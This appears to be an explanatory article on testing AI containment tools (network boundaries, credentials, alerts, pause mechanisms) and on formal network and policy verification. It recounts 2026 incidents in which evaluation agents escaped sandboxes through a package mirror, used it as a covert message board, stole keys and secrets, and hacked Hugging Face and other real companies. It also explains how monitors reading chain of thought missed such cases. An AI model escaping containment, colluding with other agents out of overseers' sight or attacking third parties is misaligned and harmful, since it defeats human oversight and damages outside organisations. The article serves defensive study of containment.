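# Testing AI Containment Under Realistic Conditions: Networks, Identities, Secrets, Alerts and Pause Mechanisms

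## What containment tools do and what a claim about them must say

Containment tooling is the software, hardware and procedures that limit what an AI agent can reach, detect when it exceeds the limit, and stop it. AI companies and outside evaluators rely on it most while they train and test new models, before anyone knows what a model can do. Its parts come from ordinary computer security and include firewalls, access control, password vaults, alarms and emergency switches. Engineers often test them in small artificial environments that lack the shared services, old accounts, live passwords and on-call staff of a working organisation. How well such a test supports a claim about the tools depends on what the testers included and how narrowly they word the claim.

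### Agents, sandboxes and the machines beneath them

A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a model that a surrounding program connects to tools. The model writes a command, and the program carries it out and returns the output to the model, which chooses the next step. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes coding agents as reading files, running shell commands and calling external tools, in many deployments with little or no human confirmation. Rashidi separates the security of this execution layer from the behaviour of the model. Even a well-behaved model can do damage if nothing constrains its commands, while a system that blocks a hijacked model's action leaves the attacker with nothing gained.

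A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the agent's commands run. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists the limits it should impose, including a restricted view of the files, bounded network access, and no credentials without an explicit grant. The model usually runs outside the sandbox. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a design in which the evaluation program also stays outside and sends commands in at the model's request. UK AISI distinguishes three axes of isolation: which tools the model can use, whether it can break out to the host machine, and what it can reach over the network. A sandbox can be strict on one axis and still leave another unrestricted.

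Engineers commonly build a sandbox from containers or virtual machines, which differ in how they use the kernel, the core of an operating system that manages memory, files and hardware for all other programs. An attacker who controls the kernel controls every program running on it. Containers on one machine share that machine's kernel, so a single kernel flaw can expose the host and every other container on it. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel, but it uses more memory and takes longer to start. Docker, which makes container software, now sells sandboxes that give each agent a small virtual machine, or microVM, as Docker's *Isolation layers* explains. *Isolation Levels*, part of the manual for the testing platform used by the non-profit evaluator METR, describes a middle option called gVisor, a substitute kernel that sits between a container and the host's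 kernel. An exploit for the host's kernel then hits the substitute instead. The manual adds a warning that applies to all of these designs: "Isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does."

### Why evaluators switch some safeguards off

A company that offers a model to the public trains it to refuse dangerous requests and uses classifiers (separate programs that screen inputs and outputs) to block others. These protections interfere with measuring what the model can do. If a classifier interrupts an attempt to break into a test computer, evaluators cannot tell from the low score whether the model could have succeeded. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company runs such evaluations without the production classifiers to estimate maximal cyber capability.

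So the most capable models have the fewest safeguards when they are given hacking tasks, and containment tools have to make up for the missing safeguards. They don't always succeed. In July 2026, agents in one of these evaluations reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A year earlier, UK AISI had said its main concern at the time was accidental damage to infrastructure, but noted that some of its evaluations deliberately test whether an agent can escape. Even the same firewall needs different tests for an agent that might cause damage by accident and for one that is trying to escape.

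### Five components

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for placing outside evaluators within AI companies, points out that controls such as sandboxing and network policy determine what an agent can reach even when it acts beyond its permissions. But a sandbox depends on the services around it, and *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) argues that containment must not rely on any single proxy, container or policy. Five components do most of the containment.

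The network boundary is the set of controls that decide which systems a workload can exchange data with, and it must deny every unapproved connection. It mainly controls egress, the traffic that leaves the contained environment. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, a sandbox on METR's platform can by default reach only the cluster's own name service and the sandbox's sibling containers. Many tasks need more access, if only to install software. A package mirror is an internal service that fetches and stores public software packages, so that sandboxes can install them without contacting the internet directly. But the mirror itself usually contacts the internet, so it can open a transitive path, a route to a forbidden system through a permitted one. For this reason, *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* treats package mirrors as security boundaries in their own right.

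The identity system issues accounts, roles and tokens (temporary digital passes), and it must deny any action an account has no right to take. The secret store holds passwords, keys and tokens, and it must withhold them from any software not authorized to use them. An agent that presents a stolen key passes the identity system's checks as the key's rightful owner, so even perfect permissions give little protection once the store has leaked. One remedy is to keep real secrets away from the agent, and *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* recommends synthetic ones unless a real credential is indispensable. A tester can also plant a canary credential, which has no legitimate use, so that any use of it raises an alert.

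The alert route is the chain from a sensor's signal to a person or program that decides and acts. It must flag a breach while there is still time to respond, so a correct entry in a log that nobody reads is not enough. The pause mechanism is any means of halting AI workloads, from a software command to cutting a network link or electrical power. It must stop them whether or not the agent cooperates. METR offers operators one command that ends a run gracefully and another that tears it down immediately.

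Alerts and pause mechanisms must be independent of the system they monitor or stop. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* proposes running logging and kill mechanisms on identities and infrastructure that the agent cannot reach. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) similarly argues that a robot's software stop command provides no independent boundary if it waits in the same blocked message queue as everything else.

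In this invented example, an AI company runs an evaluation cluster with the equipment below.

| Component | What it must do | In the invented cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Network boundary | Deny | 400 sandboxes without direct internet access, and one package mirror that can reach the internet |
| Identity system | Deny | Tokens that last 60 minutes |
| Secret store | Withhold | 200 secrets |
| Alert route | Notice | A pager that an on-call engineer carries |
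| Pause mechanism | Stop | A power cut-off for the racks of accelerators, the specialised chips that run the models |

A test of one sandbox would miss several possible failures, even among the few components listed here. All 400 sandboxes share the mirror, so every agent in the cluster could exploit a single flaw in it. A token that the identity system issues one minute before a pause may stay valid for 59 minutes after it unless somebody revokes the token. Cutting power to the racks stops the models running on them, but not a program that an agent has already started on a machine elsewhere.

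### Synthetic tests, replicas and live tests

A tester could examine the cluster in three settings. The first is a synthetic test, run in an environment that the tester builds with weaknesses or targets in known places. Sandbox-escape benchmarks, which measure how often a model finds a planted flaw, are one example. Synthetic tests are inexpensive and repeatable, and they harm no one outside the test if the agent succeeds. They usually leave out the complications of a real cluster, such as a mirror shared with other teams, the account of an employee who left two years ago, or an on-call engineer who is asleep. Singh and colleagues write that security test ranges typically model the attacker too narrowly and the target too abstractly. They add that results from a testbed do not extend beyond the hardware, software, workload, timing and environment of the test.

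A replica is a separate copy of the production environment, with the same software and configuration but without real data or secrets. It can expose a faulty rule or an unexpected route between two services, which a purpose-built sandbox may not contain at all. It usually lacks the load of real users, the habits of real staff, and any change that somebody made to production after the copy. It also lacks the real secrets, by design, and so cannot show whether one of the 200 has leaked into a log file. Nor is it automatically harmless. Singh and colleagues warn that once a test environment includes production interfaces, a host credential or a software bridge can carry the effects outside, even when the rest is simulation. (A digital twin, in their vocabulary, keeps a data link to the real system, which may widen the attack surface. A replica in the present sense has no such link.)

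A live test runs on the production systems themselves under agreed limits. It is the only kind of test that involves the actual accounts, secrets and people. The worst case goes untested, because the limits that make the test acceptable also forbid the most damaging actions. A live test of the invented cluster might page the engineer at night, but it is very unlikely to give an agent a real administrator's key. Live conditions are also hard to repeat, and a timing fault that no log captured cannot be reconstructed afterwards.

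None of the three settings can replace the others. A replica is poorly suited to measuring how long the engineer takes to answer, but testers need somewhere other than production to try a thousand escape attempts.

### From "the sandbox is secure" to a scoped claim

A scoped claim names the component, the configuration, the assumed attacker, the test and the date for which it holds. "The sandbox is secure" doesn't specify which component is secure, against whom, or on what evidence, so no particular observation would count against it. A scoped claim for the invented cluster might read: "On 1 October 2026, with version 12 of the firewall rules in force, a test agent with administrator rights inside one sandbox, and no credentials from elsewhere, tried 90 direct connections to internet addresses and completed none." This claim does not cover the package mirror, an agent with a stolen token,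 or version 13 of the rules, so a reader can see which tests are missing and ask for them.

Singh and colleagues give a more formal version. A system U showed property P in sandbox S, over the set of scenarios C that the testers actually ran, given interventions I, measurement procedure M and assumptions Λ, and with a stated uncertainty Q. A broader conclusion D about deployment follows only as far as Λ justifies it. The assumptions fall under six headings:

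- fidelity: which features of the real setting the test reproduces
- coverage: which events and attacker positions the scenarios include
- observability: what the monitors cannot detect
- containment: how much harm the test itself could do
- transfer: why the result should carry over to the target setting
- governance: who reviews the record, and how it enters a decision

Their worked examples include driving and industrial control, where U is the machine's controller and the sandbox is the apparatus for studying it. In a containment test, the tooling becomes U, and the agent, or a human tester in its place, supplies the scenarios. The same form still applies, as does Singh and colleagues' rule that a deployment claim can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. If a company tests its firewall exhaustively but never tests the pager, its claim that "we would catch and stop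 an escaping agent" can be no stronger than its evidence that the pager works.

A claim about containment should specify the configuration, because one label can cover different protections. METR's "strict" setting normally keeps a sandbox off the shared kernel. But none of the platform's hardened runtimes can pass through a GPU, so if an operator allows one under the strict setting, the part of the sandbox that uses it runs in an ordinary container on the shared kernel. METR's standing network guarantees cover only Kubernetes sandboxes, and it tells users of other providers to verify isolation themselves. METR also notes that the controls on its microVM networks do not stop a sandbox from sending data to an allowed host, for example by uploading it to a package index.

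The assumed attacker matters just as much. *Airlock* (2026), a design from Imperial College London, pairs the agent's virtual machine with a second one that mediates all its network and storage traffic, each in its own hardware-isolated enclave. The stated protection covers network rules, file rules and credentials, even if the agent has fully compromised its own machine. Such an agent is a far stronger attacker than one that only tries forbidden addresses. In the reported measurements, the design reduced file performance by under 15 per cent, increased network delay for small messages by under 15 per cent, and cut network bandwidth by half or more. These figures help an operator judge whether the slowdown is acceptable, which is separate from whether the protection works.

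### A claim with its limits attached: DreamBench-SWE

Sarthak Singh's *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark from outside the containment field, is a good short model of the practice. It tests whether coding agents remember what they learned in earlier sessions on the same software project. The final task of each sequence requires an arbitrary piece of information from an earlier session, and hidden programs check the answer. An agent that could read those programs or the reference solutions would not need memory, so the benchmark works only if agents cannot access those files.

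Singh claims only filesystem isolation. Each agent works in a container that holds the current task and a read-only copy of the login material for the model, while the answers stay outside. Singh states, "We do not claim network isolation," because the agent program runs inside the container and needs a network connection to call a model on a company's servers. The prompt tells the agent not to make network calls, but Singh rightly does not count this instruction as a control. METR's arrangement avoids this difficulty because the program that calls the model runs outside the sandbox.

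Singh's evidence is proportionate to the claim. All three acceptance tests passed. The agent's container could not see the answer files, and both the agent and a second model that processes its memories failed to reach a planted canary while still doing their jobs. Checking that they still worked matters because a broken container would also fail to read the canary. The set-up fails closed, so if isolation is unavailable, the run records a failure instead of continuing without it. Singh also published the list of folders that the container could access in the reported run of July 2026, and warned that a future debugging change could expose the answers again.

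This caution followed an audit of the experiment's first version, which found that agents could read outside their task folder and could reach the hidden answers. Singh stopped treating those results as positive evidence and reran the work in containers. Three tests are still few, and they cover only files that an agent might open by ordinary means. A claim about containing an agent that can exploit the shared kernel would need a different test.

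## What the containment failures of 2026 revealed

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published accounts of agents that reached the internet from evaluations meant to be sealed off, and then broke into other organisations' systems. The shared services and credentials involved were ones the companies used every day, and the agents chose their own routes, so no tester had designed these conditions. The two network boundaries failed in different ways, and a test that would have caught one failure could easily have missed the other.

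### How OpenAI's agents got out

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container and controlled the container's network access separately. Some workloads had no internet access, while others could browse through a centrally controlled cache. OpenAI used JFrog's Artifactory as its package mirror. The sandboxes could contact the mirror, and the mirror could contact the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the mirror had this access only to download and install packages.

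Agents began to misuse the mirror about two months before the break-in. On 8 May, an agent in a training run needed online documents that it could not open, and it tried and failed to get them through the mirror. Four days later, another agent left a note in the mirror asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the mirror served as a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The agents could do this without a software flaw because OpenAI had given many workloads the same credential for the mirror, and any agent holding it could write files there.

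By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them send requests to the internet through the mirror. In late June they took administrator control of it, and on 4 July their heavy use put it out of service. OpenAI took the damaged mirror offline on 5 July and put a rebuilt one into service early on 6 July. Its engineers had removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the functions agents had exploited to become administrators, and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. Later that day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt mirror failed. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the mirror's return, agents used it to reach a public bug-tracking site. OpenAI attributes this second escape to a separate, previously unknown flaw. The agents soon had a new message board too, this time one that didn't require a login.

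On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then reached the internet through the mirror. The controls on direct connections had worked, so the claim that "no sandbox completed a direct connection to the internet" could have been true and still given no protection. The missing check was for an indirect path through the mirror. OpenAI has since drawn the same conclusion about shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links.

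OpenAI also says it "had tested and validated this sandbox" before the incident. It does not describe those tests, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI tested the mirror or treated it as a trusted part of the environment.

The tasks gave the agents a reason to try to escape. The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were also more likely to use the board. Agents may therefore make few escape attempts in a containment test with short, solvable tasks, even if they would try much harder to escape in a real evaluation.

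### Which identities and secrets the agents obtained

The shared credential caused problems beyond the message board. When many workloads share a credential, the identity system cannot tell them apart or revoke access for only one. In June, agents used the credential and a flaw in an old token-renewal function to get a valid administrator token from the mirror. One agent then created a permanent account. A permissions review would have shown that the credential was shared and allowed writing, but it probably would not have revealed the renewal flaw, which JFrog learned of only when OpenAI reported it on 6 July.

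A second identity failure involved the mirror's signing key. The mirror signs each token it issues and accepts any token with a valid signature, so whoever holds the key can make an administrator token. Agents stole this key on 13 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found the key material and the means to decrypt it in parts of the mirror's storage that anyone could read without logging in. They made a new administrator token, and the mirror accepted it. Deleting the accounts that agents had created would not have stopped them, because they could make another token. OpenAI had no check that searched shared storage for readable keys, and the stolen key still worked six days after the theft.

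From the mirror, the agents reached the machine it ran on and then gained administrator control of the cluster. They found tokens for OpenAI's software build system on a compromised machine, and with the access they had gained, they read 956 secrets from the company's cloud secret store. These included the mirror's master keys and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. As far as the published account shows, the store had no flaw and accepted valid credentials. A useful test would have been to take one build token and count what it could access.

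The agents also created public entry points in OpenAI's cloud that potentially exposed part of its internal infrastructure to internet traffic. The network boundary depended on the identity system too, because an account with enough rights could change it. OpenAI says this activity in its own infrastructure did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in, though it did set off the alert that led to the discovery.

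For that break-in, the agents used credentials that OpenAI had never issued. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. Over the next three days, agents used such credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on 41 of its production machines. They obtained credentials for its databases, private network, code repositories and staff messaging. An inventory of OpenAI's own secrets could not have revealed this risk, because an agent with internet access can use any credentials that other people have left in public.

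### Anthropic: a prompt that described the wrong network

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its incident on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for agents that had reached the internet from sealed environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 evaluation runs found three incidents across six runs.

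All three occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Irregular, an outside company, had built the environments. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew about the connection.

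In the first incident, the exercise's fictional company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reach the simulated target and attacked the real company instead. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

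The network boundary failed here as well, but the models did not have to break anything to get past it. Anthropic contrasts this "open path" with the unknown vulnerability in OpenAI's case. It says the missing check was a careful validation of all internet access paths before the evaluations began. Such a check has to start from every machine an agent may use, including those it is supposed to break into, because a probe from the first container alone could miss a connection on the next machine.

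The prompt did nothing to restrict network access, and it set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Anthropic thinks the models might have treated real systems differently if the prompt had told them they had internet access. If so, falsely telling them they had no access did more harm than not mentioning it would have.

### How Anthropic's account changed

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, adds a fourth incident that the July review missed. It happened in January 2026, three months before the earliest of the others, in an environment from the same partner. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it had been unable to abort its task. The July review had used an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the search overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic's staff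 came across them in August while assembling material for METR.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and sent 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, to Claude for review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity, so the total remains seven runs.

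Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it had called them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model itself behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Its main evidence was the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, in which they regularly described the real internet as a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have used what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

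By then, researchers had rerun the models from points within the original transcripts, changing the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the changes made it less plausible that it was in a simulation, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued in most of the reruns. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify its next step.

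Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. Under the July explanation, testers could plan for an agent that strays outside by mistake and stops once it realizes its mistake. Given the September findings, testers need to plan for an agent that may continue even then.

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff, for an initial eight weeks that the parties can extend. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that METR's report of 5 November 2026, on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, is separate from this investigation. Anthropic says Irregular is conducting its own investigation. UK AISI has also reported an incident from its own testing of Mythos 5, but Anthropic had not yet assessed that incident in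 September.

### Open paths and unknown flaws

The table below lists the main assumptions behind the two companies' arrangements, some stated by the companies and others implicit in the design.

| Where | What was assumed | What was true | Which test would have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sandboxes | An agent without a direct connection cannot reach the internet | The package mirror could carry its requests | Take control of the mirror and try to contact an outside server that the tester owns |
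| OpenAI's sandboxes | Agents on separate tasks cannot communicate | They could all write to the same mirror | Leave a marker from one sandbox and look for it from another |
| OpenAI's shared credential | It only gives access to packages | It allowed writing, and a flaw turned it into administrator access | List what the credential permits, which shows the first problem but may miss the second |
| OpenAI's rebuilt mirror | The repairs made it safe to resume evaluations | Another flaw let agents out within two days | Take control of the rebuilt mirror and repeat the outside connection |
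| OpenAI's signing key | Only the mirror can issue administrator tokens | After the theft, key material lay in storage that anyone could read | Search the storage regularly without logging in, and try any key that turns up |
| Anthropic's exercises | The environment has no internet access | The partner's machines were connected | Try one outside connection from every machine an agent can use |
| Anthropic's exercises | The target company is fictional | A real website had the same name | Look up every invented name on the public internet |
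| Anthropic's first review | The search covered every run with internet access | It overlooked a set of runs | Compare the list of searched runs with network records for every environment |

Some of these tests are more dependable than others. In Anthropic's exercises, nothing blocked the connection, so a single probe from the right machine would have succeeded and exposed the mistake. The hard part is choosing which machines to probe from and repeating the probe whenever somebody changes the set-up. Companies have little excuse for skipping this work, because it is inexpensive.

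An unknown software flaw is much harder to find, because a probe reveals it only if it happens to trigger it. The rebuilt mirror withstood three attempts on 6 July, but agents got through it on 8 July. Repeating the June attack would have shown only that OpenAI had closed that particular route. A long series of failed probes can show that those probes fail, but it gives little evidence of what would happen against an attacker looking for something new.

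Testers can avoid part of this problem by assuming that the flaw exists. They give themselves control of the mirror, as if an agent had taken it over, and try to reach an outside server from there. This would very likely have worked on OpenAI's network, since agents used the mirror to visit sites unrelated to software packages. One probe is enough to reveal the open path, though it doesn't reveal the flaw itself. An independent firewall could then restrict the mirror to approved package registries. OpenAI's new design applies the same principle by assuming that any single workload, service or machine could be compromised.

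Even this restriction leaves some exposure, because a mirror that can contact a registry may also be able to publish there unless another rule prevents it. The package that Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI shows how far the effects of publishing can spread. Testers would need to try sending data to approved destinations as well as trying to reach forbidden ones.

Some flaws remain in a system after they become public. On 19 July, agents escaped from a container on OpenAI's mirror by exploiting a kernel flaw that was already public. Engineers can find such flaws by comparing installed software with lists of published vulnerabilities, without attacking anything. But this flaw was recent, so the comparison would have helped only if they had run it often and acted quickly on the results.

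### What case reports leave out

A company that reports on its own incident chooses the logs, the level of detail and the wording. Outside evidence supports some of OpenAI's account. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. When OpenAI later found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. The address of OpenAI's mirror also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. These records are good evidence for the attack on Hugging Face but cannot confirm what happened inside OpenAI's network.

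Outside reviewers examined parts of what happened on that network. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate key findings, although OpenAI had engaged it as an adviser on the response. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a contractor from the research organisation Redwood Research, focuses on the agents' conduct, so it is less useful for judging whether OpenAI's network controls were adequate.

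That question is now part of a lawsuit. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, claiming that the company violated the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes Bonta's allegation that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". The state seeks court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices, civil penalties and the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replies that the suit singles the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

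California alleges that OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public by the time of the suit but had told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If so, OpenAI's public self-reporting covered about a third of the cases. The article explains that the larger figure counts cases the company itself reported, not separately confirmed attacks. The state also cites an escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had announced stronger security. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

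Public incident reports are a biased sample, even when companies are candid. Incidents become public because they harmed someone or because a company searched for a particular kind of event. Companies don't write incident reports when a sandbox holds, so the reports cannot show how often containment works. Most of the cases described here also come from hacking evaluations in which the developer had removed safeguards and instructed the model to attack. They are strong evidence that such failures can happen, but a poor basis for estimating how often ordinary agents would cause them.

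Incidents that nobody noticed are the hardest to count. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had detected the intrusion. The January incident went unrecognised for about seven months. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic's initial scan had also looked complete.

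Larger scans can also miss incidents. Anthropic found that one set of its newer monitors, which read a model's chain of thought after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The first stage of the 481-million-transcript scan depended on visible signs of internet access, so it might have missed an agent that only left notes for other agents in an internal mirror, as OpenAI's agents did in May.

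## What can be proved from network rules and access policies

An engineer can look for some containment failures before they happen by analysing the firewall settings that control where a packet may go and the policies that control what an account may do. A program can check these rules against every possible packet or request. The result is a mathematical proof about the written rules, and it holds for the real system only as far as the system matches those rules.

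A test that sends real traffic covers far less. In the scoped claim about the invented cluster, a test agent tried 90 direct connections. Basic firewall rules check five packet header fields: the protocol, the two addresses and the two port numbers. In IPv4, which is still common, these fields take up 104 bits, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ combinations. Testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 600 trillion years.

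### Checking packets in groups

*Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown, 2012) avoids this problem by handling packets in groups. It treats a header as a string of L bits and ignores what the bits mean. A pattern such as 10xx, in which each x can be 0 or 1, stands for four headers. The method models each router, firewall or other device as a transfer function, which maps the headers arriving at a port to the headers that leave and their exit ports. A firewall removes some headers from the set, and an address translator rewrites some of their bits.

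To find out whether machine a can send anything to machine b, the program starts with a pattern of all x's, which represents every packet that a could send. It applies the transfer function of each device in turn, along every path to b, and combines whatever arrives. If nothing arrives, no packet can get through. Otherwise, the program works backwards to find out which packets from a would reach b.

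Kazemian and colleagues give an example in which a sends packets with 8-bit headers to b through five devices. The first router passes only headers that begin with 1001 or 0011, and a firewall then keeps only those that end in 10. After another router, an address translator and a switch, b can receive 10010x10 and 01011x10, where x is 0 or 1. Tracing these headers back shows that a must have sent 10010x10 or 10011x10. So only 4 of the 256 possible headers get through, and the translator changes two of them.

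Checking headers one at a time takes up to 2^L steps, where L is the header length in bits. Checking them in groups takes time proportional to dR², where d is the largest number of devices on a path and R is the largest number of rules in one device. This estimate assumes that each group matches only a few rules at each device, which Kazemian and colleagues expect in real networks.

The method was tested on Stanford University's backbone network, which had more than 757,000 forwarding entries and 1,500 access rules. In about 13 seconds, the tool confirmed that the restrictions between the student dormitories and the computer science department matched the administrator's notes. It also found that packets to ten addresses could circulate between two virtual networks until a hop limit stopped them. Each virtual network had its own protection against loops, so an engineer who checked them separately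 would have found nothing wrong.

### Checking a configuration before anyone installs it

The Stanford analysis used forwarding tables from a working network, so it could find a fault only after somebody had installed it. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* (Fogel, Fung and colleagues, 2015) introduced Batfish, which starts from the configuration files. It works out which routes the devices would choose from those files, then checks the resulting forwarding tables. An engineer could use such a tool to check new firewall rules before installing them.

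Fogel and colleagues ran Batfish on the configurations of two large university networks whose operators knew of no faults. It found 191 violations of three consistency rules. The operators confirmed that 119 of these caused undesirable behaviour and had fixed 33 by the time the paper came out. One fault was a typing error in the name of a filter list, which was easy to miss when skimming the file because a filter still appeared to be in place. Since no list had the mistyped name, the router accepted every route announcement, and one university department could have diverted traffic meant for others.

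One of the consistency rules says that a packet that arrives in normal operation should still arrive after a link fails. For containment, a packet that the network normally blocks should stay blocked after a failure, when traffic might take a backup route that bypasses the firewall. Batfish could check this too, because it accepts any property that an engineer can express in first-order logic.

The original Batfish checked only the link failures and outside route announcements that its user supplied. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification* (Beckett, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that removes much of this limitation by searching all the stable states that a network's routing could settle into. The method found 120 violations in 152 real networks belonging to a large cloud provider. Batfish was also slow at first, taking nearly four hours to compute the forwarding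 tables for a network of 75 devices. According to *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023), the rebuilt version can analyse 2,735 devices and answer 100 reachability questions in five minutes, which is fast enough to run the check before every planned change.

Cloud networks need their own models because their components are virtual. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks* (Backes, Bayless and colleagues, 2019) describes Tiros, a tool that analyzes networks on Amazon Web Services (AWS) without sending any packets. Tiros combines a general description of how AWS components behave, a snapshot of one network, and a question, such as whether anyone on the internet can log in to any of its machines. A solver looks for a packet and a path that satisfy all three.

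On 10,000 real snapshots, the faster of two solvers took a median of 1.39 seconds and at most 2.6 seconds. On an artificial network of 10,000 machines with a very large number of distinct paths, the same solver took almost an hour, while the other took 81 seconds. These are Amazon's own measurements, but they suggest that the solvers could easily handle an evaluation cluster with 400 sandboxes.

### The package mirror as a stepping stone

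An agent may take over a machine and send new packets from there, so tracing a packet to its destination is not enough. Tiros covers one such case with a rule for remote logins, under which a machine can tunnel to another if it can log in to it directly or through a chain of intermediate machines. The same reasoning works for a package mirror.

The invented cluster can serve as a directed graph, in which each system is a node and an arrow from x to y means that the rules let x open a connection to y. Suppose that the firewall rules allow only these connections:

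| From | To | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Every sandbox | Package mirror | Install packages |
| Every sandbox | Log collector | Record activity |
| Package mirror | Internet | Fetch packages |
| Package mirror | Secret store | Fetch the mirror's own registry password |

Let D(x) be the set of systems that x may connect to, and let C be the set of systems, other than the agent's own sandbox, that the tester assumes the agent has taken over. The calculation starts with the set D(sandbox). It then adds D(x) for every system x in the set that also belongs to C, and repeats this step until the set stops growing.

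If C is empty, a sandbox can reach:

- the package mirror
- the log collector

The internet is not on this list, so the claim that sandboxes have no direct internet access is true. Now suppose that the mirror is compromised, so that C contains the mirror. D(mirror) consists of the internet and the secret store, and the agent can now reach:

- the package mirror
- the log collector
- the internet
- the secret store

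A transitive path now runs from the sandbox through the mirror to the internet, as it did at OpenAI, even though no rule has changed. There is still no arrow from any sandbox to the internet, so "no direct internet access" is still true. If an independent firewall limits the mirror to one approved registry, the same calculation shows that the sandbox can reach that registry instead of the whole internet.

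The choice of C matters more than the arithmetic. A cautious engineer can repeat the calculation for every shared service and every pair of them. A cluster with 50 shared services has 1,225 pairs, and checking them all at 1.39 seconds each would take less than half an hour.

This graph also misses some paths, because an arrow shows who may open a connection, but data can flow both ways once the connection is open. No arrow joins any two of the 400 sandboxes, so all 79,800 pairs count as isolated. If the mirror accepts uploads, any pair can exchange messages through it without compromising anything. To find this path, the engineer has to draw arrows for the movement of data, from the sandbox to the mirror for uploads and back for downloads. The mirror's permissions, which do not appear in the firewall rules, determine whether uploads are possible.

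### Turning permissions into formulas

Amazon's Zelkova applies similar reasoning to permissions. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, explain how it translates an AWS access policy into logic. A policy is a list of statements, each of which allows or denies certain actions by certain users on certain resources, sometimes under further conditions. A request succeeds if at least one "allow" statement matches it and no "deny" statement does. With A for "allow" statements and D for "deny" statements, the policy becomes:

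(A₁ or A₂ or …) and not (D₁ or D₂ or …)

Zelkova passes the formula to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or shows that there are none. To check that policy X allows no more than policy Y, Zelkova has the solver search for a request that X allows and Y refuses. If none exists, the check passes.

In the paper's example, policy X lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. Y allows every request that X allows, but it also lets a stranger read the answers, because the denial applies only to students. A security team can use this comparison by writing its limit as a policy, such as "only the deployment role may read these secrets", and checking every real policy against it.

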